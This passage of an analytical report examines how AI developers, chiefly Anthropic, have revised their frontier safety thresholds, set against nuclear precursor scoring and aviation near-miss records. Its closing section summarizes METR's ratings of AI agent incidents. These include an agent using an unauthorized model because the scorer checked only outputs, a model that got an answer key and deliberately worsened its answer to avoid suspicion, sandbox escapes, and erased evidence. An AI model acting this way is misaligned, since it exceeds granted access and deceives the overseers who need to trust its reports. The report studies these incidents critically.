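The NRC does this by making the quicker routes harder to justify. An operator that thinks a limiting condition is wrong should normally apply to amend its license, and the public ordinarily gets 30 days to comment. If time is short, the agency can cut the notice period. In an emergency, it can approve a change first and announce it afterward, if the change involves no significant hazard. It may insist on the full process if the operator created the emergency by applying late. Temporary relaxation is the last resort, and operators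 who want more than five days of it must explain why they cannot get an amendment in that time.

The procedure also lets the regulator end a relaxation early for any reason, but grant one only if the operator meets all the criteria. AI developers could usefully copy this by letting a single safety official tighten a threshold at once, while requiring published reasons and outside agreement to loosen it.

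Delaying revisions will leave some thresholds too strict for weeks after evidence shows that they are, a particular problem in a field where a new model can appear within a month. A developer that revises its thresholds between releases may be able to tolerate this. The delay is much harder to accept when a finished model is awaiting release, and a revision made then is difficult to tell from a waiver.

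## Have AI developers kept the thresholds they set for themselves?

Anthropic has admitted few breaches of its own safety thresholds, but it has often changed them. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a *frontier safety policy*, a document stating which model capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. By July 2026 it had revised that policy eight times. The biggest revision, in February 2026, greatly narrowed a general commitment to stop when safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written that their requirements may depend on what rivals do.

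Anthropic publishes a reason for most of its changes, so few of them count as threshold drift in the strict sense. It is harder to judge whether those reasons would have persuaded someone with no model to train or release.

### What became of the promise to pause

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which appeared a week after Anthropic's first policy, set out what such a policy should contain, and its recommendations come close to a complete precommitment. A developer would name the capabilities it could not yet handle safely, the protections each would require, and the tests that would give early warning. It would be prepared to pause if its protections lagged behind its models' capabilities, and it would let outsiders check that it followed the policy and did not rush changes to it.

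METR also allowed an exception. A developer might in some cases carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic made an early commitment in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies. It promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

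Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put the stronger safeguards in the industry list, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking anyone else to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models by itself. The research organization RAND, for example, had judged the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "currently not possible".

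The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

Two conditional duties to delay survive in an appendix, and both concern models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

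- Anthropic must delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

Neither condition looks likely to be met soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes clear evidence of a safe lead hard to find. Strong evidence that every competitor has contained the risk would also be hard to find after the summer's events at OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it always had that freedom, and the reminder does not commit it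 to pausing.

### The smaller revisions

Anthropic's change log shows what else moved. The table leaves out the threshold for AI research, whose history is long enough to tell separately.

| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more evaluation and faster preparation | At the level first chosen, this ability did not warrant the stricter safeguards | Looser |
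| Oct 2024 | Staff run tests specified in advance | Staff argue that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often | Mixed |
| Oct 2024 | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent rounds crowded out better testing | Looser |
| Mar 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Review all thresholds at each upgrade | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | Looser |
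| May 2025 | Security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | The main weapons risk comes from large numbers of users, not from theft | Looser |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic decides when to seek outside review | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand one, and approves the reviewers | None in the change log | Tighter |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk report | At least 200 employees see it | Some material is too sensitive for a growing company | Looser |
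| July 2026 | No duty to disclose redactions | Anthropic must disclose that it made them | It already did so | Tighter |

Most of these changes loosened the rules, but simply counting them makes the record look worse than it is, because some of the old rules were crude. A careful assessment every six months may catch more than a rushed one every quarter. The timing of the May 2025 change is more troubling, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first applied that standard to a model. Its argument about insiders may be right, but Anthropic made it public only when the standard was about to constrain the company.

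The October 2024 revision also followed four small breaches, which Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced a specified test, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It changed the policy as part of the remedy for three of the four breaches, and one of the two lessons it drew was that it needed more flexibility. The three-day delay was trivial, but a company that doubles the interval between evaluations after missing a deadline makes another lapse less likely without necessarily becoming more careful.

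A safeguard can also lapse while the written policy stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It had not noticed that the filters were off when it published its previous risk report in February, and it had to revise that report's conclusion on biological and chemical risk.

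### The other developers

By early 2025, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all published policies of their own, according to METR's *Updates*. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such policies.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, scored each model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

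OpenAI can loosen its safeguards under certain conditions. METR's exception called for a developer to admit that its own work was no longer safe, whereas OpenAI has to conclude that relaxing its safeguards adds little danger, which is much more comfortable for a company to announce. The public notice is still valuable because it distinguishes changing a rule from ignoring it.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended its mitigations to the whole industry and wrote that it might adopt them itself depending on whether others adopted similar ones. It tightened the framework that September by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to some large internal uses of models.

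Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, was stricter on paper, since the company would stop developing any model whose risk it rated "critical". Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model was acceptable for release if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. A numerical threshold like that is hard to fudge, but this one would have let xAI release a model that lied in 49% of cases.

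Most of these thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than its past behavior. OpenAI's message board in Artifactory would not obviously have crossed any of them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a category for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, but it calls for a written argument that sabotage is unlikely and doesn't specify how many incidents, or how severe, would require work to stop. A developer could fully follow its policy and still become habituated to anomalies.

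### One threshold in full

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is the best test of whether a developer can keep to a written threshold, because its models have approached the threshold and it has rewritten the threshold several times. The threshold addresses the fear of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI until progress is too fast for anyone to check.

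| From | What would cross the threshold | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | New threshold (tighter) |
| Mar 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress | Clarification |
| Feb 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Looser, since the entry-level threshold went |
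| Apr 2026 | A doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, not merely in researchers' productivity | Clarification that ruled out the easier reading |
| July 2026 | A doubling over both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | Looser in one case |

The entry-level threshold was the first to become difficult to rule out. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that making this judgment was becoming harder and more subjective than it would have liked. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* later found that the assessment in Anthropic's February report had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had become too capable for the tests. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that the report did not adequately support this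 conclusion.

Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the rewritten policy, which had no entry-level threshold. To its credit, Anthropic had already acted as though the model might have crossed the old threshold. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was roughly what the old policy would have required, and gave METR an unredacted copy to review.

A lot depended on the April change, though it looks minor. In Anthropic's own example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Gains multiply, so twice that pace means 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not 18.

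Now suppose that AI tools double the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rises ninefold in the year, while computing power still only triples. The combined gain is 27, and the overall pace has risen by a factor of

ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5

which falls short of the threshold. With computing power growing as before, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in the year, three times its normal pace, to reach 81. And doubling researchers' productivity may not even double algorithmic progress, since experiments still need computers to run on. Anyone who had read the February wording as a doubling of productivity would have expected it to trigger much sooner.

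Anthropic explained the July change with a hypothetical case in which progress from other sources slows. Without AI tools, the yearly gain would fall from 9 to 3, but the tools keep it at 9. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been (ln 9 / ln 3 = 2), but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count because the trend might continue rather than speed up. That fits the threshold's purpose, but it also means that a developer could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing this part of the threshold. A separate test would apply if models could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost.

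The July wording has two strengths. First, it compares progress partly with a fixed baseline, the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Staff who get used to rapid progress cannot raise this baseline, as they could with a moving average. Second, the threshold counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so it can trigger before the acceleration happens.

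### From "not met" to "met"

The new wording took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered its models as of July 15. The company concluded that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quoted it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company's best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between models. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" and raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

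METR reviewed the two assessments on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For the automated research assessment, METR had extensive access to other private data.

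METR used that access to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the August report had understated the acceleration. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" in July.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the policy concerns capabilities as a whole, and AI tends to do best on well-specified tasks. Outsiders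 cannot settle whether progress reached the policy's doubling because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR said much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time that month, and it reported its next decision to investors. In an amended prospectus, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company's safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated November 9 and stated that this model did not meet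 the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, because one statement concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Its remaining duties to delay also depend on whether such a model exists or is imminent, and on the facts about competitors described above. Meeting the threshold by forecast, with no existing model across it, may therefore have triggered very few obligations. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it fell behind on the required safeguards.

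### Learning or drift?

Anthropic defends flexible thresholds largely by pointing to biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real people would be better evidence, but stronger models are available by the time the trials finish, and the results so far have been ambiguous. A company setting a threshold in 2023 could not have anticipated all these difficulties.

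In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, cautiously sided with the company. It judged honesty about constraints better than commitments that nobody would follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. There is also some evidence that nonbinding goals can get work done. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic finished in October 2026, almost three months early, though it had chosen the goal and the deadline and assessed the result itself.

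The best evidence against the rewrite comes from Anthropic. When it listed what its old policy had achieved, it began with the stronger safeguards it had built to comply. The binding requirement had worked where the company could meet it. Anthropic had much less experience with a requirement it could not meet, and it rewrote the policy before reaching that point.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Mowshowitz's later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a leading lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Mowshowitz also expects labs to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed the line. The post accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, since otherwise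 nobody would dare write strict ones, but Mowshowitz thinks the bar for loosening them is too low when an event is already pending.

The dates support the critics up to a point. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first applied, dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after struggling to rule it out, and revised the acceleration threshold a week before the date its August report covered. But people tend to find the flaws in a rule when they first have to use it, so a developer that was honestly learning would make revisions at much the same times. Barkett and colleagues proposed testing whether revisions follow safety information or competitive events, but that doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic's reasons for the February rewrite included both.

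Four months after the July change, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This counts in its favor, because a company that only wanted to keep the threshold out of reach would probably not have made that announcement. But the announcement followed METR's review and appeared in a prospectus, where misleading investors can be costly, so outside pressure may deserve part of the credit.

Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy remains weak. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or wait for comments. It issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, about one a month. A 30-day comment period, like the usual one for nuclear license changes, would have been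 awkward at that rate, but it would have let outsiders argue about the July wording before Anthropic applied it.

### The delays of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic slowed down although no threshold required it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation than it had at the time. This is the opposite of habituation, because Anthropic raised its standard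 before training began and without waiting for an accident.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait directly slows the feedback loop that the research threshold concerns, and it gives staff time to notice problems before a model helps build its successor.

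In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay's effect on safety will depend on what Anthropic's staff do to improve security and alignment before January.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic's delays are voluntary, so it can shorten or drop them at will. It may still turn them into rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company gave itself until that date to produce a policy on how fast AI development should go. The postponed training run is due to begin the same month.

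## Can near-miss records show that danger is growing?

A fixed severity threshold misses a series of events that each fall just short of it, even if they come a little closer to disaster every month. To notice the trend, somebody has to record the near misses, judge how serious each one was, and look at the whole series.

Nuclear regulators have used near-miss records to track danger for the longest time. An *accident precursor* is an event that contains part of the sequence that would lead to a serious accident, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been scoring precursors at American reactors for more than 40 years. Its record can reveal a large change in danger over decades, but it is much worse at revealing a rise over a few years, because most of the risk comes from a handful of events. A record is also useless if nobody studies it, as the midair collision near Washington in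 January 2025 showed.

### Scoring a near miss

In 1978 a committee reviewing the NRC's first major study of reactor risk urged the agency to analyze precursors as they appeared. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, an inquiry concluded that both the industry and the regulator had to evaluate operating experience systematically. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the program to those two recommendations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began the first precursor study for the NRC in 1979, and the NRC published it in June 1982. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits the program with pioneering the field.

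Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. A contractor screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discards about 85% of them. For the serious cases among the rest, analysts enter the failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant, leave everything else at its usual chance of failing, and calculate how likely the event was to damage the reactor's core. The result is called the *conditional core damage probability*.

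Suppose three barriers stand between an event and an accident, and the first has failed. The second fails with probability 0.05 and the third with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the event scores

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or one chance in 2,000. Independence matters a great deal here. If both barriers rely on the same power cable, the third might fail one time in five once the second has failed. The score would then be 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, which is 20 times higher.

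The NRC can score a fault even if nothing happens, based on how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it lasted. Suppose a plant discovers that a backup generator was broken for three months in which nobody needed it. If the plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, the chance of losing it in those three months was 0.0125. If the other generator fails 2% of the time and the last source of cooling fails 1% of the time, the broken generator added about 0.0125 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 2.5 in a million, to the chance of core damage.

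The agency sorts the scores into bands, which match the colors it uses for inspection findings.

| Chance of core damage | Precursor program's term | Inspection color |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
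| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

The three-barrier event would be an important precursor, and the broken generator would be an ordinary one.

The lowest cut-off has an exception for unexpected reactor shutdowns, which must also score at least as high as a standard loss of cooling equipment would at the same plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana cut off part of the plant's outside power and took 41 minutes to put out. The event scored 6 in a million, but Waterford's own cut-off was 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor. The rule keeps routine shutdowns from dominating the record, but it also excludes some events that would alarm most people.

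Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. One broken pump may matter little while a second pump works, but having both out of action during the same six weeks can be dangerous. Analysts can miss some overlaps because they go back no more than a year and plants do not usually have to report the failure of a part when the system has a spare.

### Why the count misleads

A plant operator might have ten precursors in one year, each scoring 0.00001, and four the next year, each scoring 0.0001. The number of events has fallen by 60%, so a manager who reported only that number would report an improvement. But the scores add up to 0.0001 in the first year and 0.0004 in the second, so the danger has quadrupled.

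Real precursors are just as uneven. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American reactors had 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Those two, which both began with a loss of outside power, carried on average more than 60 times the average risk of the other 72.

Adding up the scores is therefore better than counting events, but the sum is erratic. One more event like those two would have raised the decade's total by about a third. Even if the true average stayed at two such events per decade, roughly one decade in seven would have four or more by chance. An organization that tracks the sum will get false alarms, but if it tracks the count instead, it will be reassured when danger is growing. The NRC publishes both, along with separate trends for the more serious bands.

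### What the nuclear record shows

The NRC recorded 74 precursors over the decade, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. It found no statistically significant trend in either their number or their total risk, and took this as a sign that its oversight remained effective. There are too few events to support much confidence in that conclusion. If precursors occur independently at about seven a year, a test like the NRC's would miss a steady doubling of the rate over ten years about half the time.

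Emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, tying the program's three-year record, set in 1990–1992. The NRC noted the increase but also found that the ten-year trend in generator failures was not significant. Both findings are correct, but a plant manager would be unwise to wait for the ten-year trend to become significant before investigating the increase.

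The longer record is more informative. The NRC lists eight significant precursors between May 1985 and February 2002, and none in the 22 years after that. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although changes in the risk models may account for some of it.

The NRC still runs the program and published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. By then, the agency had also used the record to justify less inspection. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), who runs the agency's staff, proposed cutting inspection hours by 38%. King cited a fall of about 60% in the yearly number of precursors since 2000 and noted that emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. The commissioners approved the plan on March 25 (Herrera, 2026,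 *Staff Requirements*).

As the ten-and-four example shows, a falling count is a poor argument for fewer inspections. The absence of significant precursors is a better argument, since it suggests that the plants became safer. But it cannot show how much of the improvement depended on the inspections that the NRC is now cutting.

Fewer inspections could also make the record less complete. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings. The plants had reported seven of those eight events themselves, so the program would probably have caught them anyway. The eighth, a generator failure at Waterford, reached the program without a plant report. Losing even one precursor in ten could be serious, because that one could carry most of the year's risk.

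Earlier in 2026 the commissioners had also decided that several White findings at one plant would no longer combine to push it into a category with closer oversight, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The stated aim was to treat White findings according to their actual significance. Yet three separate faults that each add 4 in a million to the chance of core damage together add 12 in a million, an increase the NRC would have rated Yellow if a single fault had caused it.

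### The hole in the reactor head

The last significant precursor on the NRC's list is from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In early 2002, workers found that corrosion had eaten a cavity into the reactor vessel's steel head, leaving little more than a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC scored the plant's condition at 0.006, six times the cut-off for a significant precursor. That score covers several faults found on different dates, including cracked nozzles in the head, an emergency drain that debris could have clogged, and pumps that might have failed when needed.

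Corrosion on that scale takes years, but the precursor program could score it only after someone had found it. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had the best evidence. During earlier refueling shutdowns, its staff had seen deposits of boric acid on the head. Operators add this acid to the cooling water, and the staff blamed the deposits on leaking flanges above the head, a familiar nuisance. But acid was also escaping through a cracked nozzle and dissolving the steel.

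The NRC also had some of the evidence. In August 2001 it warned plant operators about cracked nozzles at similar reactors, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. It then agreed to let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. FirstEnergy had explained away the deposits, and neither the company nor the NRC treated the plant as in immediate danger. A precursor program can miss a case like this because it depends on reports, and people don't report warning signs they think they understand.

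### The close encounters near Washington

At Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, by contrast, the danger had been on record for years before the crash of January 29, 2025. An Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided as the jet came in to land, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter was on a published route along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the runways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its chair told Congress that a helicopter at the route's maximum height over the eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airplane (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

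The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designs the routes and runs the control tower, had the tracking data. From January 2018 to February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The NTSB's preliminary report, as cited by the aviation magazine FLYING, counted more than 15,000 near misses between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. The larger number covers the shorter period, so the two counts must use different definitions. Neither total shows whether encounters were becoming more frequent, but either should have made someone question the route.

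The FAA looked at these events, but mostly one at a time. According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, it asked whether anyone had broken a rule rather than whether the system as a whole was becoming dangerous. Many of the encounters probably broke no rule, because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for visually avoiding airplanes, and an encounter at 500 feet could comply with that procedure. A review that checks only for violations will pass every such encounter, no matter how many occur.

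People who worked with the route had noticed the problem. After an airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing, local controllers and others formed a working group, which recommended moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. A retired FAA specialist who worked at the tower as a contractor also raised concerns with the tower's manager. FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter charts, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews for the Washington area.

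The Army knew even less. It had no program for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting systems, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). As a result, its safety staff did not know that helicopters routinely flew above the route's altitude limit. Other organizations that might have spotted the pattern had limited access to the data, FedScoop reported.

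Controllers also got more warnings than they could use. In the half hour before the collision, an automatic conflict alert sounded in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Homendy cited research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and every alert looked the same, whatever had triggered it. Near-miss reports can encourage habituation if nobody separates the serious ones from the rest.

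Even after the crash, the FAA's published safety review of helicopter routes at American airports left out National Airport. In January 2026 the agency told the NTSB that it had since analyzed the airport in depth, but had not shared the analysis by the time the NTSB finished its report.

### A lucky escape feels like a success

Experiments suggest that people often misread near misses even when they have the facts. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) proposed that managers count a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterward. In one of their experiments, two groups received the same data on failures, but only one also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. This design separates felt risk from calculated risk, and Dillon and Tinsley argued that felt risk can fall while calculated risk stays the same.

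*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) drew security professionals' attention to experiments that Matthew Cronin and his co-authors published in 2012. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that *almost* happened became more cautious. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect how much risk its readers take.

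Airlines show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In 2016 the same two researchers and Peter Madsen published a study of American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other carriers, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that carried no clear sign of danger. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out every other difference between airlines as an explanation.

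Some reassurance after an escape is reasonable. Suppose engineers think a fault causes disaster either 1% or 10% of the times it appears, and consider both equally likely. If the fault appears once and nothing happens, the probability that it is the safer kind rises from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

After ten escapes in a row, there is still about a 28% chance that the fault is the dangerous kind. Most people would think that much less likely after ten safe flights.

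A score like the NRC's helps because it depends on which barriers were left, not on whether they held. In the three-barrier example, the event scores 0.0005 whether the plant recovered in a minute or came within seconds of an accident. But an analyst still has to estimate how often the remaining barriers fail, and someone who has watched them hold 50 times may be tempted to lower the estimate.

### When more reports are good news

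Tracking data can show that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, but not what the pilots were thinking. After the Washington collision, an Army instructor pilot told investigators that he sometimes answered a controller's traffic warning before he had seen the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Homendy thought the instructor on the accident helicopter probably had the same habit. Safety analysts would have wanted to know about this habit years earlier, but only a pilot could have reported it.

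Pilots and controllers may keep quiet about their own mistakes for fear of being punished. To encourage them to report, NASA has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf since 1976. Pilots have less to fear from reporting to NASA than to the FAA, which can suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person involved reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

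Confidentiality does not remove every pressure against reporting. The Washington Examiner reported that staff in the FAA's air traffic organization feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because reports made a facility look bad. A tower may therefore have few reports because it is safe or because its staff are afraid to file them.

The number of voluntary reports is very hard to interpret because it depends on both how many near misses occur and what share of them people report. Suppose an airport has 100 close encounters in a year and pilots report 20 of them. The next year it has 80, but a campaign for openness persuades pilots to report half, so there are 40 reports. Reports have doubled even though close encounters have fallen by a fifth. A manager who punishes the airport for the increase will probably get fewer reports the following year and learn less.

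The best way to tell whether danger is growing or people are just reporting more is to compare the reports with a second source that does not depend on people's willingness to report. If tracking data show 80 encounters and pilots reported 40, the reporting rate is 50%, and an analyst can separate changes in reporting from changes in danger. Where no such source exists, the mix of reports is weaker evidence. People are more likely to report a frightening event than a trivial one, so when reporting improves, most of the additional reports should be minor. A rise in the most serious reports is harder to explain by better reporting.

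The NRC faces the same problem with the companies it regulates. Since early 2026, a White finding that a plant identifies itself no longer counts toward the plant's safety rating, although inspectors still follow it up. Morgan Lewis describes this as an incentive for plants to find their own faults. The change may well produce more honest reports, but the ratings will be a weaker guide to how many faults a plant has. AI developers have an advantage because they can search their logs for anomalies without waiting for anyone to report them, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

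## How could the severity of AI anomalies be tracked over time?

A developer can compile a long list of anomalies by searching its logs, but it can't tell whether they are getting worse until somebody rates each one. The most careful public attempt at such ratings is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which collected 44 incidents at major developers and rated each on two scales. But METR rated them as a single collection, and nobody appears to have published ratings that outsiders could compare from one year to the next.

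### METR's two scales

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each case for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), overreach includes breaking out of a sandbox and using resources the agent was not meant to have. Deception includes lying to a user and erasing evidence.

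An agent can score high on one scale and low on the other. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a task that required Claude Opus 4.6 to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit. Opus found someone offering a free model online and used that instead, reasoning that the scorer would check only its outputs. This behavior is mainly overreach. In another case, a model got hold of the answer key, then made its answer worse because a perfect score might look suspicious, and that deception is more worrying than the original cheating.

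Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from agents that stayed within the task's bounds, through those that subverted routine security or monitoring, to those that resisted an active human investigation or a shutdown. METR then had Claude Opus 4.7 place each incident within its tier. The model scored overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), so the model was probably judging its own conduct in some of them.

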